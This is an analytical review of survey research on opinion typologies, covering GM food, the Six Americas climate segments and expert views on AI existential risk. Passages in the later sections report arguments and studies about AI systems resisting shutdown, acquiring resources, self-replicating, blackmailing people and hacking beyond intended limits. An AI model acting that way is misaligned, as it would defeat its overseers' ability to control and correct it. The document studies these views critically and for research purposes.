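Dividing the answers to each of two questions into two categories always gives four groups, so the table cannot show that Europeans come in four types. The shares also exclude everyone who said "don't know" or chose the neutral answer to either question, so the 62% is a share of the 4,524 people with definite views, not of the European public as a whole. The questions' wording also matters, since only 32% of this group saw a benefit, while 46% of Europeans in the same survey agreed that GM food was useful.

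The typology is still informative because it shows differences that a single scale from hostile to favourable would hide. The trade-off group and the uninterested group each gave one favourable answer and one unfavourable one, so a simple count would put them together. Yet 52% of the trade-off group wanted to encourage GM food, against 27% of the uninterested group. Perceived benefit mattered more than perceived risk. Among people who saw a benefit, those who also saw a risk were 29 points less likely to want GM food encouraged. Among people who saw no benefit, the difference was only 10 points.

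The relaxed group trusted government, industry and shops more than the trade-off group did, but was no more optimistic about technology in general. The sceptical group was less trusting, less optimistic and less knowledgeable about biology than the trade-off group. Optimism about technology was therefore associated with seeing benefits in GM food, but not with dismissing its risks.

Gaskell and colleagues also suggested that the groups reason differently. On their account, the trade-off group weighs benefits against risks, while sceptics see no benefit and so do not go on to weigh the risks, which means that reassuring them about risk achieves little. The statistical support for this is weak. In a model that also included trust, knowledge, optimism, education and gender, allowing the effect of risk to depend on perceived benefit raised the variance explained from 27.0% to 27.3%. Gaskell and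 colleagues acknowledge that people may simply give benefits and risks different weights. The finding that many people reject a technology because they see no point in it does not depend on the theory about reasoning.

### Global Warming's Six Americas

The best-known use of LCA to study public opinion about a contested risk concerns climate change. *Global Warming's Six Americas 2009* (Maibach, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz, 2009) divided American adults into six segments, mainly to help campaigns decide whom to address and how. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) described the full method and the survey behind it.

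In autumn 2008, 2,164 adults from a nationally representative online panel completed two questionnaires, roughly two weeks apart. The questionnaires took about 50 minutes in total and measured 306 variables, 36 of which became indicators. The indicators covered beliefs about global warming, involvement in the issue, behaviour (such as using public transport or boycotting companies) and views on what government, companies and citizens should do. A worldview about AI would likewise include beliefs about both the danger and the remedy.

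| Segment | Share of adults, 2008 | Say humans cause it | Worry (1–4) | Thought given to it (1–4) | Support for nine policies (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 88% | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| Concerned | 33% | 79% | 3.08 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| Cautious | 19% | 49% | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 39% | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 8% | 1.56 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1% | 1.12 | 2.82 | 2.00 |

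The Alarmed were convinced that global warming is an urgent threat and were already changing how they lived and shopped. The Concerned agreed about the problem but did less about it. The Cautious were less certain and felt no urgency. The Disengaged had hardly thought about the subject and chose "don't know" more often than anyone else. The Doubtful tended to think that any warming was natural and would do no harm for decades. The Dismissive were as certain as the Alarmed, but believed there was no problem.

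The team chose six segments by judgment. They considered only five, six and seven because they wanted a result that campaigns could use. They ran the analysis from 5,000 random starting points and got the same solutions again, so the segments did not depend on a particular starting point. But the BIC, for which lower is better, kept falling as segments were added, from 133,330 with five to 132,695 with six and 132,331 with seven. The team called the last difference small and preferred six because it was easier to interpret. By the usual rule of thumb, though, a BIC difference above 10 is strong evidence for the model with the lower value, and the seven-segment model's was lower by more than 360.

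That does not mean there were really seven Americas, because several indicators were near-duplicates, and such overlap can keep the BIC falling past any sensible number of groups. Three indicators asked about the effect of a person's own actions if they acted alone, if Americans in general did the same, and if people in all modern industrialised countries did. Others asked whether people had rewarded or punished companies and whether they intended to. The researchers chose the number of groups on practical grounds because the statistics did not settle it.

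They then checked whether the segments predicted support for nine specific policies, such as fuel-efficiency rules and a petrol tax. Segment alone explained 41% of the variation, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographic characteristics. Some of the segments' predictive power was inevitable, because the indicators used to define them already included general questions about how much the government should do. They also entered the segments as a single number, from 1 for the Dismissive to 6 for the Alarmed. The result therefore shows that position on a scale of concern predicts policy support, but they did not test whether six separate types predict it better.

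The segments differed more on some policies than on others. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the Dismissive averaged 2.96 for more research into renewable energy, close to "somewhat support". The Alarmed averaged only 2.50 for a higher petrol tax with the money returned through lower income tax.

### Sorting people with four questions

Few surveys have room for 36 questions about one subject, so the project produced shorter forms. Maibach and colleagues built a 15-question version that put 84% of the original respondents in the right segment. It was most accurate for the Disengaged (97%) and least accurate for the Doubtful (60%).

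Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018), in *Six Americas short survey*, cut the 15 survey questions to four. They used a machine-learning method to rank the questions by how well they predicted people's segments, then added them to a statistical model one at a time until it classified about 70% of each segment correctly. The four questions cover how worried people are about global warming, how important the issue is to them personally, and how much they think it will harm them and future generations. Among respondents not used to build the model, accuracy ranged from 70% for the Doubtful to 87% for the Dismissive. Most errors put people in a neighbouring segment, especially between the Alarmed and the Concerned.

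The four questions cover worry, importance and expected harm, but not causes, policies or behaviour. If they are enough to recover most of a typology based on 36 questions, the other questions were largely measuring the same thing.

The Disengaged are the exception, because the answer "don't know" identifies them best. In a telephone survey in Colorado, the four-question form identified only 62% of them correctly. Chryst and colleagues note that people are less likely to say "don't know" on the phone. The measured size of this segment therefore depends partly on how researchers conduct the survey.

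### How the segments have changed in size

The segments have changed size a good deal, sometimes quickly. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) reported in *Global Warming's Six Americas in March 2012 and November 2011* that the Dismissive grew from 7% of adults in 2008 to 16% in January 2010, then fell back to 10% by March 2012. Maibach and colleagues suspected that the recession, the publicity over climate scientists' stolen emails and campaigns by industry had contributed. They had reason to rule out a faulty survey instrument, since no segment had differed by more than three points between two surveys taken within a month of each other.

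The Alarmed then grew from 15% in 2013 to 28% in 2023, while the Cautious shrank from 26% to 15%, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming's Six Americas*. The rise was not steady. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2023) reported in *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022* that the Alarmed had fallen from 33% to 26% in fifteen months. They were again at 26% in autumn 2024, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab.

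This record cannot show that the same six groups have existed since 2008. The researchers fitted the classes once, to the 2008 data, and then used the same rules to sort each later sample. Those rules will always produce the same six categories, however public opinion has changed. To find out whether the groups have lasted, researchers would have to run a fresh analysis on new data and see whether the same classes emerged.

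New analyses in other countries have found different numbers of segments. Chryst and colleagues list six in one Australian study and four in another, six in India, five in Germany (with no dismissive group), and three in Singapore. The studies used different questions, so the countries may differ less than these counts suggest. Still, the range of results shows that opinion about climate change does not naturally divide into six segments.

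### Whether individuals stay in their segment

Each national survey questioned a new sample, so the surveys can't show whether individuals stay in the same segment. Chryst and colleagues had limited evidence on this from 241 people who answered the four questions twice, 14 to 21 days apart. The two classifications correlated at 0.66. Excluding the Disengaged, who numbered only two or three, between 45% and 76% of the people in each segment were placed in the same one the second time.

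Few people can have changed their minds about climate change in three weeks, so much of this movement must be measurement error. The published table shows 19% of the Alarmed becoming Cautious and only 4% becoming Concerned, which is odd because Concerned is the segment next to Alarmed. The labels may be in the wrong order, since many programs list categories alphabetically, which would put Cautious before Concerned and Dismissive before Doubtful. If so, most of the Alarmed who moved became Concerned. The overall rate of movement is the same either way.

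Better evidence comes from New Zealand, where Milfont and colleagues followed the same people from 2018 to 2019. Their typology was separate from the American one and had five profiles instead of six segments.

| Profile | Share in 2018 | Share in 2019 | Stayed in it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Believer Concerned | 60.4% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Somewhat Climate Believer Concerned | 8.7% | 8.9% | 29% |
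| Climate Sceptics | 3.7% | 4.5% | 53.9% |

The other two profiles, Moderate Climate Believer Concerned and Undecided/Neutral, held 19.0% and 8.2% of people in 2018.

Milfont and colleagues call the largest profile the most stable, and it did keep the highest percentage of its members. But it held 58.6% of everyone in 2019, so it would have kept 58.6% of its members even if people had moved between profiles at random. The Climate Sceptic profile would have kept only 4.5% by chance but kept twelve times that, making it by far the most stable relative to chance. The largest share of those who left it (25.3% of all Sceptics) became undecided.

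In Milfont and colleagues' totals, the most concerned profile shrank while the undecided and sceptical profiles grew, which seems to contradict their report that more people moved towards belief and concern than away from it. People in the less concerned profiles were individually more likely to move towards concern, but the most concerned profile is so large that even a small rate of departure outweighs those moves.

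Uncertainty in the middle segments fits how Americans have described their own views. A May report from Yale/George Mason University (2011) found that 73% of the Disengaged and 58% of the Cautious thought they could easily change their minds about global warming.

### How far the segments form one scale

The main criticism of the Six Americas is that most of the segments simply divide a single scale running from high concern to low. Maibach and colleagues nearly said this themselves when they wrote that the segments "formed a continuum". Their data support it. The five segments other than the Disengaged fall in the same order on 17 of the 18 questions about beliefs and preferred responses. The exception is whether new technology will solve the problem without people having to change much, where the Doubtful and the Dismissive barely differ.

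The second dimension is involvement. The Alarmed and the Dismissive have both thought about the issue, hold firm opinions and have friends who agree with them, while the Disengaged score lowest on all three. Chryst and colleagues describe the typology as resting on two dimensions, acceptance of climate science and involvement in the issue. A researcher could record both as continuous scores and would probably lose little information by dropping the segment names.

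The original Six Americas study never compared its six segments with a continuous scale, so it is weak evidence that opinion consists of qualitatively distinct segments. People who borrow the typology do not always notice this. Rafe and colleagues, for instance, cite the study as having demonstrated that such segments exist, and use this to justify looking for them in views of AI.

The New Zealand profiles form a scale even more clearly, since each one scores higher than the next on all three statements. An earlier study there, using data from 2009, had found a group that did not fit such a scale, made up of the about 7% of people who believed that climate change was real but not that humans caused it. This group did not appear in the 2018 and 2019 data, even when Milfont and colleagues dropped the question about concern or forced the model to find four profiles. By then, the correlation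 between the two beliefs had risen from 0.54 to above 0.68. The researchers suggest that New Zealanders were still forming their opinions in 2009 and have since settled into consistent belief or disbelief.

One group did last in British data. Liu, Shryane and Elliot (2022), in *Attitudes to climate change risk*, used k-means clustering, which puts each person in the group whose average answers are nearest to their own. In both 2012–2014 and 2018–2020 they found a Sceptical cluster, a Concerned cluster and a "Paradoxical" cluster, whose members accepted that climate change has serious effects but did not support action against it. These people have no obvious place on a scale of concern. K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher asks for, so the method alone does not prove that the Paradoxical are a distinct type. But the same cluster appeared again in a separate analysis six years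 later, which is evidence that they are. There is no such evidence in the Six Americas record.

### What to expect of typologies of AI opinion

LCA studies of AI will probably find groups that differ mainly in how worried they are, especially if most of the indicators are questions about risk. If a survey offers "don't know" as an answer and the analysis keeps those responses, it should also find a group of people who have not thought much about AI. Analysts who discard those responses, as Gaskell and colleagues did, will not find this group.

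The number of groups will differ between studies and will mean little. It's more useful to look for combinations of beliefs that a single scale would hide. GM food is a closer precedent than global warming because it, like AI, comes with promised benefits. A survey with separate questions about benefit and harm could find people who expect a lot of both, and others who expect little harm but see no point in the technology. These two groups might have the same average opinion of AI but want different things done about it.

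The groups may grow or shrink by several percentage points within a year or two, particularly after widely publicized events. Many people near the middle will change groups between surveys, some only because they answered a question slightly differently. If opinion about AI develops as opinion about climate change did in New Zealand, the mixed groups will be easiest to find while the subject is new, and some will shrink or disappear as people learn which beliefs usually go together.

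## Two expert views: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent

If Converse was right that beliefs are most tightly linked among people who follow a subject closely, worldviews about AI should be easier to find among experts than among the public. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The paper reports two worldviews, one in which future AI is a tool that its users control and another in which it is an agent that may escape control.

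### The case for the tool view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They say it may transform society, but people should not think of it as "akin to a separate species". They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

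Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectations on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. These steps take different amounts of time, so models can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products are useful. He and Kapoor expect advanced AI, but they think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea.

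*AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). It argues that these dangers call for very different precautions if AI is an ordinary technology than if it is something humanlike. Its main remedy for catastrophic risks is resilience, and it recommends that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. This position does not require opposing regulation, and a review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

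Sceptics gave more arguments for low risk in a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the participants under invented names. The sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people after AI could do 95% of cognitive work. They pointed to self-driving cars, which have struggled with rare situations. They also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that only a small share of an AI's possible goals would give it a reason to try. One of them, "Blake", noted that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to kill every one. Others argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, and that AI trained on human data would probably learn human values.

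### The case for the agent view

Well-known defenders of the agent view include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 debate set out the reasoning for this view step by step.

On capability, they argued that developers may need only to combine and extend existing methods. AI that matches human researchers would then speed up its own development. It could affect the physical world without robots, by acting through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

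The danger comes from the goals such a system would have. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. An AI told to add money to a bank account could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. One forecaster, "Stella", argued that limiting an AI's goals would not solve the problem, because somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal and the limited systems might be too weak to stop it. She also doubted that training on human data would produce human values. A network can imitate people's behaviour without copying the mental processes behind it, and may then behave quite differently in a new situation.

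On this view, the remedies are research on alignment (making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend) and slower development. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls for urgent work on both governance and alignment. The median concerned forecaster put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. This fell to 2% if, by 2030, experts had agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, and to 9% if there had been an enforced international pause of at least six months. The 9% figure does not isolate the effect of a pause, because a world that agreed to one would probably differ from ours in other ways too.

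### What Field found

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey.

The survey's nine statements came from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety work, then turned the most common ones into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

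| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
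| 5. Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Work on safety tends to waste time and hold back progress | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

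Field then correlated the answers and drew a network, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Statements 4, 5 and 6 formed one cluster, the tool worldview, and statements 7 and 9 formed another, the agent worldview.

Respondents' views on whether to build AGI were related to their views on whether AI can be controlled. The survey asked whether humanity should build AGI never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. People who answered "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who answered "never".

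### Does the survey show two worldviews?

Field found a belief cluster but did not sort the respondents into groups. As in the invented Town A, the correlations would look much the same if experts differed only in how worried they were. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, because one answer then explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field included only five of the nine statements in the network, choosing those with the strongest correlations.

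Many experts do not fit either worldview neatly. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field assigns these statements to opposite worldviews, but if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both, since the percentages add up to 120%. Some may think the risks are exaggerated but still worth attention. Others may have had different catastrophes in mind, since a few respondents wrote that they worried more about unethical companies or slow damage to society than about rogue AI. The statement about AI welfare correlated little with the others and belongs to neither worldview.

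The differences between professions are also less certain than the table suggests. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements. The industry averages are consistent with 14 raters. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI Fellowship.

Because the survey included only seven safety researchers, a gap of less than about 0.8 points between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. The gaps are much larger on whether risks are overstated (1.70) and whether we can always turn AI off (1.64), but smaller on whether AIs will lack goals of their own (0.52) and whether they will develop self-preservation drives (0.36). The last two statements express the difference between a tool and an agent most directly, but they separate the professions least clearly. The survey is therefore better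 evidence that safety researchers are more worried than that they have a different idea of what AI is.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% answered the same way about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew these concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

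Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, because familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated. That correlation explains about 5% of the variation and would have been too weak to appear in Field's network.

Part of the link also reflects profession. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but the difference would be based on fewer than 20 people who knew the concept.

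It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. The reverse is possible, because someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how to control it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading about the risks should make sceptics more concerned.

Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

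Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this resistance as a sign of "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", but the evidence for that is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading may also be too little to change the mind of someone who has worked in machine learning for years.

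### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 debate gave people far longer to change their minds. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. To find them, the organisers started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

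Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks.

They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

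| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Range among sceptics | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Range among concerned participants | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

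When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. This also counts against the idea that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity, at least for these people. But the organisers had chosen sceptics who still gave low forecasts at the end of a tournament that had already exposed them to the arguments, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded. So the result doesn't show how a typical machine-learning researcher would react to 80 hours of reading and debate.

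It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave people unconvinced. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would narrow the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", which are questions whose answers might change people's forecasts. Almost all of those they went on to test were about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely an existential catastrophe would then be. If C is a "yes" and U is the catastrophe, the forecast after a "no" follows from these answers:

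P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with Blake, a sceptic, and "Yael", a concerned participant. They started 22.7 percentage points apart, at 0.2% and 22.9%. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% while Blake would barely move, widening the gap to 30.3 points. After a "no", Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own estimates gives a 22% chance of a "yes". The average gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, about one point less than at the start.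 On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

Most of this convergence would come from concerned people relaxing if nothing alarming happened, rather than from sceptics becoming worried. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

The 5% figure describes one question at a time. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprising events together, so the figure does not show that evidence can hardly affect the dispute. Arithmetic also limits how much a confident person can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because that alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%.

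For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. If superforecasters came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. This fits Converse's view that beliefs spread through social groups. Changing one's estimate in this way can also be reasonable, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, it suggests that they have seen good evidence.

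### The longer-run disagreement

The sides agreed surprisingly well about how capable AI will become, but disagreed about how soon it will change the world and how dangerous it will be.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100 but people do not use it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
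| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of these severe harms by 3023 | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

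Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that the two groups nearly agree on the probability of "severe harm" from AI within the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. But "severe harm" covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10, including through human misuse of AI. Two people could both say 35% while one has extinction in mind and the other a miserable society run by people with powerful tools. The groups' median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%.

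Some of the disagreement was about how to judge risk in general, rather than about AI in particular. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. The sceptic then puts the risk at 3%, and the concerned person puts it at 97%. The sceptics also gave more weight to how slowly societies have usually changed, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments about unprecedented situations.

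These results fit Field's two worldviews poorly, because the sceptics considered several futures likely and AI stays tool-like in only one of them. In others, AI becomes an agent but remains under control or shares human values, merges gradually with humanity, or causes a collapse from which people recover. One sceptic accepted the central claim of the agent view without the alarm that Field found alongside it. This person said of vastly superintelligent AI that "of course it will take power", but expected its values to be at least partly favourable to humans because people would have trained it.

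Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI risk rather than two. Their study could not have shown how experts divide, because they chose participants only from opposite ends of the range of opinion.

### How later events bear on the dispute

AI has advanced faster than the slower forecasts predicted. In the tournament before the debate, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

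Another question in the debate was whether AI would solve one of a list of famous open mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic put the chance at 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 10%. But few participants thought the answer mattered much. Given a "yes", the median forecast was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics.

Progress in mathematics is more relevant to Field's statements that AGI is too far away to worry about and that existing methods can produce it. The Olympiad results make it harder to dismiss AGI as remote, but they do not settle the matter. Field defined AGI by its ability to do scientific and technical research, and solving competition problems is not research.

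Evidence on control is harder to interpret because people's expectations affect how they understand an event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts.

The debate's list of "power-seeking" behaviours included hacking without instructions from a person, which could be just as ambiguous. Suppose testers told a model to attack a simulated system, and a configuration error let it break into a real one. Someone with the agent view could say that the model kept pursuing a goal after the situation should have made it stop, while someone with the tool view could blame the configuration error and call the break-in an accident with a powerful tool. Such a case would be evidence against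 the idea that AI stays within the limits its users intend, but it would not show that AI develops a drive to preserve itself or that people would be unable to turn it off.

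## Expert views that do not fit the two camps

Field's two worldviews differ over whether people will be able to control advanced AI. Some experts think this is the wrong question. One group holds that AI already does serious harm while firmly under the control of the companies that sell it. Another sees AI research as ordinary science and thinks talk of extinction misrepresents it.

### Present harms and company power

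*The Stories We Govern By* calls the first group critical AI scholars. They reject speculation about the far future and point to surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias. In their view, the most urgent risks are already here and are connected to power and inequality.

According to Bristow and colleagues' summary of the popular picture, people who hold this view consider much of the recent excitement about AI unjustified. They think the technology reflects and amplifies existing prejudice, and that developers have a good deal of control over its effects and should answer for them. Their remedies include strong regulation and participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it.

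People who hold this view also argue that spending limited money, talent and attention on extinction, which they consider unlikely, leaves less for helping people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A related argument is that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors and recruits, and possibly drawing regulators away from copyright, privacy and pay. But Bristow and colleagues recognise that a warning can be useful to a company and still be true.

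People worried about uncontrollable AI reply that their critics dismiss the danger without good arguments. They say that if the danger is real, fixing today's algorithms could be futile. Some also dispute that the two causes compete for resources.

Field's survey would have misplaced the critical scholars. They would probably agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, which would group them with people who see little wrong with AI, even though the critical scholars want much stricter rules.

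### AI research as ordinary science

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London make the fullest case that AI researchers see their field as normal science. They argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats. They take the word "normal" from Narayanan and Kapoor, and draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed.

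When asked what worried them most about AI, one surveyed researcher answered, "Nothing, it's just a software." Another's main worry was that people don't see that current AI is a set of statistical methods and not intelligent. A third wanted the public to understand AI in the general way they understand a washing machine or a car.

The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was started by 7,595 people, which gives the published response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Most of these respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

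Most of the experts surveyed were optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying that the risks are greater. But many shared some of the critical scholars' complaints. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

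The best-known result comes from the open question that asked people what one thing worried them most. The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, placing each answer in up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
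| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Technology companies | 2.1% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, but that figure depends heavily on how they divided the answers. They counted alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment separately, although their example of disempowerment is the "eventual disempowerment of humans" by more capable AI. Together with existential risk, these categories account for between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. They did combine other categories, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

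Karanam, who did most of her team's sorting by hand, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even so, 12% at most is a small minority. Worries about company power are no more common, since power concentration, development for profit and technology companies account for at most 9%.

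The question also measures what people worry about most, not how dangerous they think each risk is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry more about unemployment because they think it is nearly certain. The 3% figure is therefore compatible with the broad concern about catastrophic risks that Field found.

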